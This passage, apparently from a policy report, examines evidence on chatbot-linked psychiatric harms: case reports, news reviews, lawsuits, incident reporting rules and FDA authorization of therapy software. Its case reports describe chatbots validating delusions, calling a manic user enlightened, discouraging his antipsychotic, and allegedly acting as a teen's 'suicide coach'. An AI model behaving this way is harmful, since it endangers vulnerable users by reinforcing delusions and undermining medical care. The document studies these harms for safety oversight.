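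*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with mania who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

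The last three patients had all slept very little. Sleep loss can bring on mania by itself, so it is a rival explanation. But the girl said she stayed up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, so it may have harmed her by keeping her awake, regardless of what it said.

Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so a count of published cases reveals little about typical users. The count can also be unreliable. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) analyzed 35 "reported instances" of psychotic symptoms linked to AI, but some of these were commentaries or reviews.

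### What news reports add

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles in English or French that described a specific psychiatric crisis linked to a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles about 36 cases. Two people coded each article, but they didn't try to verify the events.

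Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide, 12 a psychiatric hospital stay and two a suicide attempt. These figures count articles, although the paper's abstract calls them cases. Several articles may cover the same death, so the 35 articles could describe far fewer than 35 suicides.

News coverage also distorts the mix of harms. In the US, suicide attempts far outnumber suicides, but in these articles suicides outnumbered attempts by 35 to two. The search may have contributed to this, because its extra queries included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide." The search went back to November 2022, but every article it found dated from the four months starting in September 2025, soon after the first lawsuit over a death linked to ChatGPT.

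Of the 61 articles with coded evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. More than half of the 71 articles gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four mentioned another possible explanation. Chung and colleagues conclude that the articles can't establish causality but do justify formal safety monitoring. That seems right, since the clinical reports also describe long conversations and chatbots that agree with harmful beliefs.

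### What lawsuits have put on record

That first lawsuit concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones and became his suicide coach. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he used it.

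OpenAI's account and the family's could both be partly right, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies. Neither account shows whether he would have died without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits can produce evidence that researchers rarely get, because courts can order a company to hand over conversations and internal safety tests, and can order its staff to testify under oath. But lawyers tend to choose cases with damaging transcripts, the claims in a complaint are allegations until a court has tested them, and a settlement can keep the evidence private.

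The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits against OpenAI in February. The plaintiffs who requested this allege that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and excessive agreement fostered psychological dependency. They also say their cases involve the same version of the product, which gives researchers a useful lead. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Researchers can't easily infer a trend in harm from this growth because publicity and lawyers' willingness to take cases also affect the number of suits.

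Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The cases may therefore depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on what caused any one death.

### Why counts of cases mislead

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and no effect on their risk of suicide. At about the US rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide each year. If 30% of users open the chatbot on any given day, about 4,200 of those deaths will occur on a day when the person used it. Their families could find a conversation from the last hours of the person's life, even though the chatbot did not contribute to the death.

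A small number of known cases isn't reassuring either. If the chatbot raised the suicide rate by 5%, it would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, most of which might never reach the news. If it lowered the rate by 5%, it would prevent about 700 deaths a year, but nobody could identify the people it had saved. The 36 cases in the media review are compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in the suicide rate.

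Patterns within the cases also need to be compared with base rates. ChatGPT featured in 72% of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, which may reflect its popularity rather than greater danger than its competitors. The plaintiffs in California cite a March 2025 estimate that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT. Similarly, men and boys featured in 51 of the 61 articles that gave the person's gender, but they account for about four in five US suicides overall.

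### Judging whether a chatbot caused one case

Timing is weak evidence on its own, as the 4,200 deaths show. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. We would expect a conversation on the same night if the chatbot contributed, but also if a person in crisis turned to it for comfort. Timing is more useful for ruling out a cause, since a chatbot can't have started a delusion that began before the person first used it.

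A chat transcript can be strong evidence of whether a chatbot contributed to a harm. Time stamps show whether an idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, and whether the user then acted on a reply. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's mania. There is better evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal of medication, because the transcript contains ChatGPT's advice and he cited it to his doctors. Even so, he might have refused anyway, since people with mania often refuse medication without encouragement.

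A transcript can also be incomplete. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of only one conversation and couldn't tell whether the patient had asked for a supportive style in another. The patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. Investigators could make this comparison more systematically by sending the same messages many times to both the original version and a competing model. If the original gives the dangerous reply in 60 of 100 runs and the competing model never does, the problem probably lies in the product.

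Improvement after someone stops using a chatbot is further evidence that it contributed to the harm, and a relapse after they start again is stronger evidence. But doctors usually treat the patient at the same time, so the treatment may explain the improvement. Shah and Morrin's patient was on an antipsychotic when his hospital banned ChatGPT. He later recovered fully without medication, but by then the recreational drugs he had taken had also worn off. If someone has died, investigators have neither kind of evidence.

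The delusions of Pierre and colleagues' patient returned three months after she left the hospital, while she was using ChatGPT heavily. By then she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant and slept badly while traveling. She was using a newer model, and these delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which weakens the evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

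Drug safety specialists often score such cases on the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions published in 1981. On a generous reading, this case gets:

- 2 points because the illness followed the exposure;
- 1 point because she improved after it stopped;
- 2 points because the illness returned when she resumed;
- minus 1 point because other causes could explain it.

The total is 4, which counts as a "possible" reaction. Without another plausible cause, the last item would have added 2 points instead of subtracting 1, for a total of 7, or "probable." The scale has no question about what a product said, so a version for chatbots would need one. Raters will still disagree in some cases. Bergson and colleagues found that two raters agreed 83% of the time when classifying the chatbot's role in the Vanderbilt psychosis cases.

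### Medical device reports in the US

The FDA requires reports when information reasonably suggests that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if nobody has proved the cause. The table combines the rules in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and *Section 803.10* of the federal regulations with the manufacturers' deadlines listed by RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals.

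| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturers | Events that need urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importers | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
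| Hospitals and other care facilities | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospitals and other care facilities | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

Physicians' offices don't count as care facilities under these rules. Patients and individual clinicians can report voluntarily.

The FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. The agency warns that the number of reports can't be used to calculate how often an event happens, because many events go unreported and the number of users is often unknown.

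Very few reports concern mental health software. FDA's *TPLC* database, which summarizes reports by device type, lists one from 2022 and one from 2025 for software that treats substance use disorders. The problems include an irregular heartbeat and low blood sodium, and neither report identifies a fault in the software or its use. For insomnia software, the database lists one 2023 report of disturbed sleep and neck pain.

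None of the three reports lists suicidal behavior, but this is weak evidence of safety. If 10,000 people used such software for 12 weeks and had the same risk as people prescribed antidepressants, we would expect about six hospital stays for suicide attempts. The manufacturer may never hear of them, or may not suspect its software.

The database is even less informative about generative chatbots. By November 2025, the FDA had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The devices included reSET for substance use disorders and Somryst for insomnia, according to an FDA list (2025).

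### The UK's Yellow Card scheme

In the UK, anyone can report a suspected problem with a medicine or medical device through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) explains that stronger rules took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. To help manufacturers recognize what to report, the MHRA gives examples of incidents involving mental health software, such as a therapy chatbot enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions.

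According to the MHRA's page *Digital mental health technology*, the agency has also edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that people can report problems with these products. But outsiders can't easily see what reports the scheme has received. The MHRA says its Yellow Card app shows the number of reports for medicines and vaccines, but the agency doesn't mention devices.

Regulators can learn something from reports even without knowing how many people use a product. They compare the share of its reports that mention a particular event with the same share for similar products. If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention mania, compared with 100 of 2,000 about others, the proportional reporting ratio is:

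(40/200) / (100/2,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

A ratio of at least 2, based on several cases, usually justifies a closer look. But publicity can also raise the ratio that high. Suppose 10 of the chatbot's 170 reports involve mania. If a news story then makes its users four times as likely to report mania, the count will rise to 40 of 200 and the ratio will rise from about 1.2 to 4, with no change in the risk of mania.

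### Why most chatbot harms go unreported

These duties cover only medical devices. Companies that sell chatbots for general wellness usually have no duty to report a user's suicide attempt to the FDA, and neither do makers of general assistants, even if millions of people use them for therapy. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that the UK's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about regulated mental health technologies, while wellbeing products may not have gone through the same checks. Someone in distress is unlikely to know whether their chatbot is regulated.

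Even for regulated devices, incident reporting depends heavily on manufacturers and health care facilities. *Postmarket Surveillance of Software Medical Devices* questions whether this system can adequately monitor products that people use outside those facilities. A hospital can usually tell which infusion pump a patient was connected to, but it may not find out that a patient admitted after an overdose had been talking to an app at home.

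Users may not recognize the harm, or may be ashamed of what they wrote to the chatbot. Clinicians often don't ask about chatbots, and those who suspect one was involved may not have the transcript, model version or manufacturer's address to put on the report form.

A reporting button in the app could solve some of these problems. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, in *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, explored whether people would recognize harm from these products and whether building Yellow Card reporting into apps and app stores could encourage them to report it. A button won't help if the user has died or trusts the chatbot completely, so relatives and clinicians also need a way to report.

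### Newer reporting laws

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, covers some products that fall outside medical device rules. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

These reports will show how often safeguards activate, but they won't count suicides or attempts. The law also doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one has a million users and the other has 100 million. A company that improves its detection will also report more referrals, and could look worse than one that misses most crises.

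Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so a single user's suicide after a conversation would not ordinarily qualify. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, which can include a death that the AI led to indirectly. But a company can report a death only if it learns of it and connects it to its model.

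The AI Incident Database, a public register run by a nonprofit, relies largely on news coverage, so it has many of the same gaps as the media review. But it accepts reports about any kind of AI, and a regulator's register for chatbot harms should be similarly broad, covering every chatbot that people use for emotional support, even if its maker didn't intend that use. Companies should have to report any death or hospital stay that may be connected to their chatbot, including those they learn about from a lawyer's letter.

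### What a useful report contains

The FDA's device form is a reasonable starting point. FDA's *Attachment C Summary MDR Reporting Requirements* tells companies to fill in almost every field or indicate why the information is missing. They must also provide anything relevant in their possession or that they could get by analyzing the device. For a chatbot, that standard could cover the conversation itself. A report should include:

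- the product and exact model version, with any saved memories or custom instructions that affected its replies;
- the full time-stamped transcript, starting well before the event;
- when the person first and last used the chatbot, and for how long each day;
- what happened, and whether medical or death records confirm it;
- earlier illness, medication, drug use, sleep and recent crises;
- whether the person stopped or resumed using the chatbot, and what followed;
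- whether the company's software flagged the conversation, and what staff did.

Transcripts can identify people and may contain details about their families, so the regulator should hold them securely and publish only summaries. It should normally ask the user for consent, or the next of kin if the user has died. People should be able to file a report without a transcript, because a relative may not have access to the user's account.

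Companies should report how many people used each version every month. Without these counts, two versions with 30 reports each may look equally risky even if one had 10 million users and the other 2 million. The fivefold difference in reporting rates could come from publicity or from differences between the users, but it would give the regulator a good reason to compare the versions using hospital records.

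## What the authorization of digital therapeutics shows

Regulators receive incident reports after people have been hurt, but they can also demand evidence before a product goes on sale. The FDA has done this since 2017 for digital therapeutics, software that it authorizes to treat a medical condition. The trials that supported authorization were about as small as the chatbot trials described earlier. The FDA now has to decide whether to accept similar evidence for software that writes its own replies.

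### How the FDA lets software onto the market

A company can take a device through one of three reviews, depending mainly on its risk. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes them:

- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The company has to show from its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.
- De Novo classification is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market.
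- A 510(k) notification is for a low- or moderate-risk device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which is called the predicate.

A De Novo decision also creates a category, so later products can use the first one as their predicate. The FDA usually attaches special controls, which are requirements for every product in that category. For software that delivers behavioral therapy alongside usual care, these controls include software validation, hazard analysis, labeling and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

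After release, companies have to report serious incidents, and the FDA can also order them to do research. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this for moderate- and high-risk devices if, for example, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The company has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to start. The FDA can require up to three years of follow-up, or more for some products used by children.

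The FDA could use a section 522 order to require a cohort study with a comparison group, which would be far more informative than waiting for incident reports. But section 522 covers only medical devices, so the FDA can't use it for a wellness app or a general assistant.

### What four trials could rule out

In 2017, Pear Therapeutics won the first authorization for reSET, an app for substance use disorders. EndeavorRx is a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Stanza teaches a form of cognitive behavioral therapy to people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Rejoyn, for adults who already take an antidepressant, combines exercises in recognizing emotions with short therapy lessons.

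The last column of the table gives the rule-of-three upper limit on the rate of any harm that nobody in the product group experienced.

| Product | Route | People in main trial | Treatment | Control group | Upper limit, share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET (2017) | De Novo | 399 | 12 weeks | Standard treatment | 1.5% |
| EndeavorRx (2020) | De Novo | 348 | 4 weeks | A word game | 1.7% |
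| Stanza (2023) | De Novo | 275 | 12 weeks | A symptom-tracking app | 2.1% |
| Rejoyn (2024) | 510(k) | 386 | 6 weeks | A sham app | 1.5% |

About 200 people received reSET, for 46 person-years in total. Even if none of them had been hospitalized for a suicide attempt, the upper limit on the rate of such hospitalizations would have been 65 per 1,000 person-years, which is 26 times the rate among people prescribed antidepressants. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users would have required a reSET group about 15 times as large.

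These trials recorded mostly minor adverse events. In the EndeavorRx trial, 12 of 180 children who played the game had an adverse event that investigators linked to treatment, such as frustration or a headache, compared with 3 of 168 in the control group, and none of these events was serious.

Exclusions limit the evidence further. The FDA's decision on Stanza (copy published by the consultancy Innolitics) rules out patients with severe, untreated depression and those at risk of harming themselves. But companies can test software on people with serious mental illness. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that on July 30, 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as a lack of motivation.

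The FDA accepted trials of this size partly because it considered the products moderate-risk. That judgment is reasonable for a fixed set of lessons, since reviewers can read everything the patient will see. But it also relies on an assumption about rare harms that a trial with 200 users can't test. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence before, and he called for rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool.

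### How later products rely on earlier ones

The reSET decision created the category of computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, which Rejoyn and the insomnia program Somryst later entered through 510(k) notifications. Their makers still ran trials but didn't have to look for rare harms that the reSET trial had been too small to find, so a gap in the first product's evidence can persist across the category.

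The FDA could pool the trials, as it did for antidepressants, because it receives the data from every company that applies. The result would still be weak. Ten-week trials of 200 users, one for each of 20 products, would total 4,000 users and about 770 person-years. At the rate among people prescribed antidepressants, we would expect about two hospital stays for suicide attempts.

A generative therapy chatbot will probably need De Novo review or premarket approval. A 510(k) device can use different technology from its predicate only if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and unscripted replies clearly raise such questions. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the advisers that 510(k) review would be inappropriate for these tools, and that De Novo review and premarket approval should require randomized trials.

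However, in December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, a diabetes app that uses a language model to talk with patients by voice or text. The law firm Steptoe explains that the FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, and that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose while the language model handles the conversation. A therapy chatbot can't be divided this way because the conversation is the treatment.

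The first generative therapy chatbot to pass a De Novo review would become a predicate for others. If the FDA authorizes it after a trial of 400 people, competitors could reasonably expect to run trials of about the same size. The FDA should therefore set requirements for detecting rare harms in that first decision.

### Few users and failed companies

Monitoring after release could make up for small trials, but only if enough people use the product, and companies have struggled to sell digital therapeutics. Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) reports that Pear charged more than $1,000 for its apps, failed to find a sustainable way to get insurers to pay, and announced bankruptcy in 2023. Akili, which made EndeavorRx, had poor sales and was acquired in 2024.

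Suppose the FDA ordered three years of surveillance for a product with 2,000 new users a year, each of whom used it for 12 weeks. That would give about 1,400 person-years of use. We would expect three or four hospital stays for suicide attempts in that time, far short of the 65 events needed to detect a doubling of the risk. Following every user for a year after they start would raise the expected number of hospital stays to about 15.

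A company's failure can also end the follow-up. Other companies bought Pear's main products, so someone could continue monitoring them, but a buyer may not want to track people who used an app under its previous owner. When a company closes an app, as Woebot Health did in 2025, nobody may be left to run the study, and an order to continue it would have little effect on a company with no money or staff.

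Regulators could plan for this by requiring companies to pay for follow-up in advance and, from the start, to give an independent organization their usage records and the details needed to link users to hospital and death records. Researchers could then look for hospital stays and deaths among users even if the company had closed. Popular chatbots present the opposite problem, because they have more than enough users but their companies often have no duty to study them.

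### What fixed lessons can reveal about generative chatbots

The record of fixed-content products is poor evidence that generative chatbots are safe. A program like Stanza can't agree with a delusion that nobody anticipated, so even perfect safety data on such programs would be no evidence about harmful validation. The data would also be weak evidence about dependence, because a fixed program has limited content, whereas a person can talk to a chatbot all night.

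Harms found in fixed-content products are more relevant to generative chatbots. The online skills program in SPOT, which appeared to increase self-harm, also consisted largely of prepared videos and exercises. If it did harm by discouraging people, as the investigators suggested, a generative chatbot could discourage people too and add risks of its own.

A company can also keep selling the same lessons it tested, whereas a generative chatbot's model may change after testing. The FDA's predetermined change control plans could cover some of those changes. The agency's executive summary proposes limiting automatic changes, tracking performance over time and telling users about modifications. These measures would not reveal a small increase in suicide attempts after an update unless someone also counted the attempts.

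### What the FDA's advisers recommended

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The committee thought such a product could reach people who now go without care, but it wanted better evidence than most chatbot trials have provided.

Members asked for stronger comparisons than a waiting list and as few exclusions as possible. They also wanted trials to measure daily functioning as well as depression scores, and to report how often the software missed a safety problem. Testing would start with clinicians overseeing the chatbot and proceed in steps. For versions sold without a prescription, the FDA recorded agreement that independent investigators should run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time." The committee didn't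 specify a minimum number of weeks or participants.

A control group that works well for measuring benefit can hide harm. According to the FDA's executive summary, people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so companies typically use a sham or active control that matches the product in everything except its therapeutic element. For a chatbot, the sham might be another chatbot that makes friendly conversation. If the danger comes from long conversations or emotional attachment, both groups will face it, so a safety trial also needs a group without a study chatbot.

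After release, the committee wanted companies to keep collecting the kinds of evidence they collected in the trials and to follow trends over time. It also wanted them to watch for changes in the model's performance, overuse and use for unapproved purposes, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events. This is sensible, but if the trials only asked users open questions about their health, companies would also need hospital and death records.

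The committee considered the risk much higher for a chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression on its own. For children and adolescents, the committee wanted large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight. Members also discussed whether trials should show that an autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement. If clinicians prevent some suicide attempts, only such a comparison can show the effect of removing them.

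Members of the public disagreed about how strict regulation should be. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that wellness products can stay low-risk under the existing rules and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new ones. Zuckerman responded to that general position by pointing out that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. This can happen however a product is labeled, so its intended use is a poor guide to which events the company should track.

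### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets patients use some devices before the agency has authorized them, while the manufacturers collect data. The pilot works with ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that pays providers for improving patients' health rather than for each service. Medicare is the US public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) says the agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety. Companies may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on premarket authorization, experimental devices, informed consent and ethics review. In return, the agency expects them to share data with it and eventually apply for authorization. The notice suggests interim reports, for example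 every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

Patients may still be asked for consent even if the consent rules are waived. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* notes that ACCESS providers must get enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device. Skipping ethics review would be a greater concern, because an ethics committee could ask how the company will find out about suicide attempts among people who stop using the product. When the FDA announced the first participant, it cited premarket authorization and experimental device rules as examples of requirements it wouldn't enforce, but didn't mention consent or ethics review.

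By August 21, 2026, the FDA had accepted four companies into its digital device pilot, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Two work in mental health. SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. The others are Dexcom, with a glucose program, and Cadence, with a tool for high blood pressure.

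The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices accepted into the pilot are effective for their uses in it. When Moen checked the FDA's list of AI devices in late September, none of its 1,614 authorizations was for a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

### How Unpacked works

Unpacked started rolling out on August 27, according to a company announcement carried by City AM. Patients talk to the voice agent in scheduled 20-minute calls and don't need a smartphone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment.

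Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes layers of software around the general-purpose language model that writes the replies. One layer checks each patient message for risk, sends a patient in danger to a human, and adds clinical context and instructions to the prompt. Another checks each draft reply before the patient hears it.

Limbic tested this system in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine*. The study enrolled 227 people with concerns such as low mood, who reported no risk of harming themselves. Each had one session with a human therapist, a standalone language model or a model inside Limbic's system. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts for therapeutic skill, and Limbic's system scored higher than both alternatives.

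This is good evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, but weak evidence about rare harms. Even if all 227 people had used Limbic's system and none had had a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of such events would still have been 1.3%. One session is also too short to show dependence or a slow decline.

The results for Limbic's risk detector also leave out the number that the FDA's advisers wanted. Limbic reports an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. This score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged messages that are truly risky:

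F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

An F1 score of 0.69 doesn't by itself show how many patients in danger the software would overlook. A detector can get that score by catching 95% of risky messages with 54% of its flags correct, or by catching only 54% of risky messages with 95% of its flags correct. It would miss 1 risky message in 20 in the first case and almost half in the second. Clinicians who review sessions may notice some of the patients it misses.

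Limbic also analyzed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its products. Another language model scored the quality of the therapy, and clinicians checked a sample of 128 transcripts. If researchers had followed all 8,920 users and found no cases of a particular harm, they could have excluded a risk above about 1 in 3,000. But the analysis measured only what happened in the conversations, so it can't exclude a risk of that size.

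### What Limbic's patients could reveal

The pilot offers Limbic a way to reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries, according to Fierce Healthcare, though far fewer will enroll. The table shows what a study could detect at different enrollments if Limbic followed every patient for a year and compared their rate of hospital stays for suicide attempts with a known base rate of 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. The last column gives the increase that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm.

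| Patients | Expected hospital stays | Detectable increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | To about 3.6 times the base rate |
| 10,000 | 25 | About 65% |
| 100,000 | 250 | About 20% |

A new service might plausibly enroll 1,000 to 10,000 patients, though this is a guess. At the upper end, the study has fairly high power in the table, but only if the assumed base rate is right. Unpacked is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or for frail patients over 80. If these exclusions cut the base rate to a third, 10,000 patients would have about eight hospital stays without the chatbot. A chatbot that tripled their risk would produce about 25, the number Limbic expected, so it would look harmless.

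Six-monthly reports would be even less informative at first. If 10,000 patients joined evenly over a year, the 5,000 enrolled by the first report would have been followed for three months on average. We would expect about three hospital stays among them, or six if the chatbot doubled the risk. A test with the same limit on false alarms would have only about a 29% chance of detecting that doubling.

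FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* restricts participation to devices that don't present a potential for serious risk, so companies have good reason to exclude the patients most likely to be harmed. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is unsuitable for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions protect patients, but if the FDA later allows wider use, the pilot will have produced almost no evidence about the people who are added.

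In its notice, the FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan but not for a control group. Medicare could help provide one, because its claims and enrollment records already cover many hospital stays and deaths. If Limbic can't treat everyone at once, it could invite eligible patients in random order and compare those invited first with those still waiting. Investigators would find hospital stays the same way in both groups, including for patients who hung up after one call. Detecting a doubling would take about 9,400 people per group for a year, and more if many declined the invitation. The comparison would measure the effect of Unpacked with clinicians on duty, which is how patients now receive it.

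### Accepting more uncertainty before release

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, on generative AI in medical devices. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and the FDA took comments until October 19.

The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper would judge risk on two scales. One runs from software that only gives information to software that acts on its own, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A therapy chatbot could rank high on both if it treats severely ill people without supervision. Innolitics places Unpacked lower on the second scale because of its exclusions and clinicians.

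Before release, companies would run tests without real patients, possibly using simulated ones, and then confirm the results with real users. Innolitics reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward, an approach TEMPO already uses.

The main argument in favor is that trials large enough to detect rare harms take years, while people already use general assistants for support. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, made a similar case to the advisers, urging the FDA to take account of rapid model changes and widespread unregulated use, and to support purpose-built systems with human oversight and structured monitoring. In its comment on the paper, the telehealth advocacy group ATA Action asked for change control plans, manufacturer accountability, and joint federal and state "sandboxes," where companies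 can try products under supervision (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

Critics had attacked this approach at the advisory meeting, nine months before the paper came out. Abrams said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that companies could use authorization to defend themselves when injured users seek compensation. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor software that keeps changing. Innolitics is enthusiastic about the new products but also finds it unclear how the FDA would enforce monitoring.

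The critics have the stronger case unless the monitoring can detect the harms that were still uncertain at release. A company could collect millions of conversations and satisfaction ratings without learning how many users attempted suicide. Even if it counted the attempts, it might attribute any that the chatbot caused to depression if it had no comparison group.

Germany's deadline for evidence on health apps is a useful precedent. Since 2020, its regulator has been able to list an app provisionally, usually for a year, while public insurers pay for it and the company completes a comparative study. The regulator can remove the app if the study doesn't show a benefit. These studies have a comparison group, but they mainly test whether an app helps, so they can miss rare harms. In the UK, Limbic's earlier products fall into Class IIa, a medium-risk class that requires an outside body to assess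 a device before sale. A device can be certified this way before anyone has studied rare harms in a large population.

The FDA could combine a deadline with the two-stage approach it once used for diabetes drugs. Before release, a company might have to rule out a tripling of suicides and suicide attempts, which takes about 26 events if the chatbot has no effect. At the rate in the adult antidepressant trials, that means following about 1,400 people per group for a year. After release, the company would have to rule out a 50% increase, which takes about 191 events and 21,000 person-years. If the company didn't submit the second study by the deadline, the authorization would lapse. The first trial would be larger than any chatbot trial described here but much smaller than SPOT.
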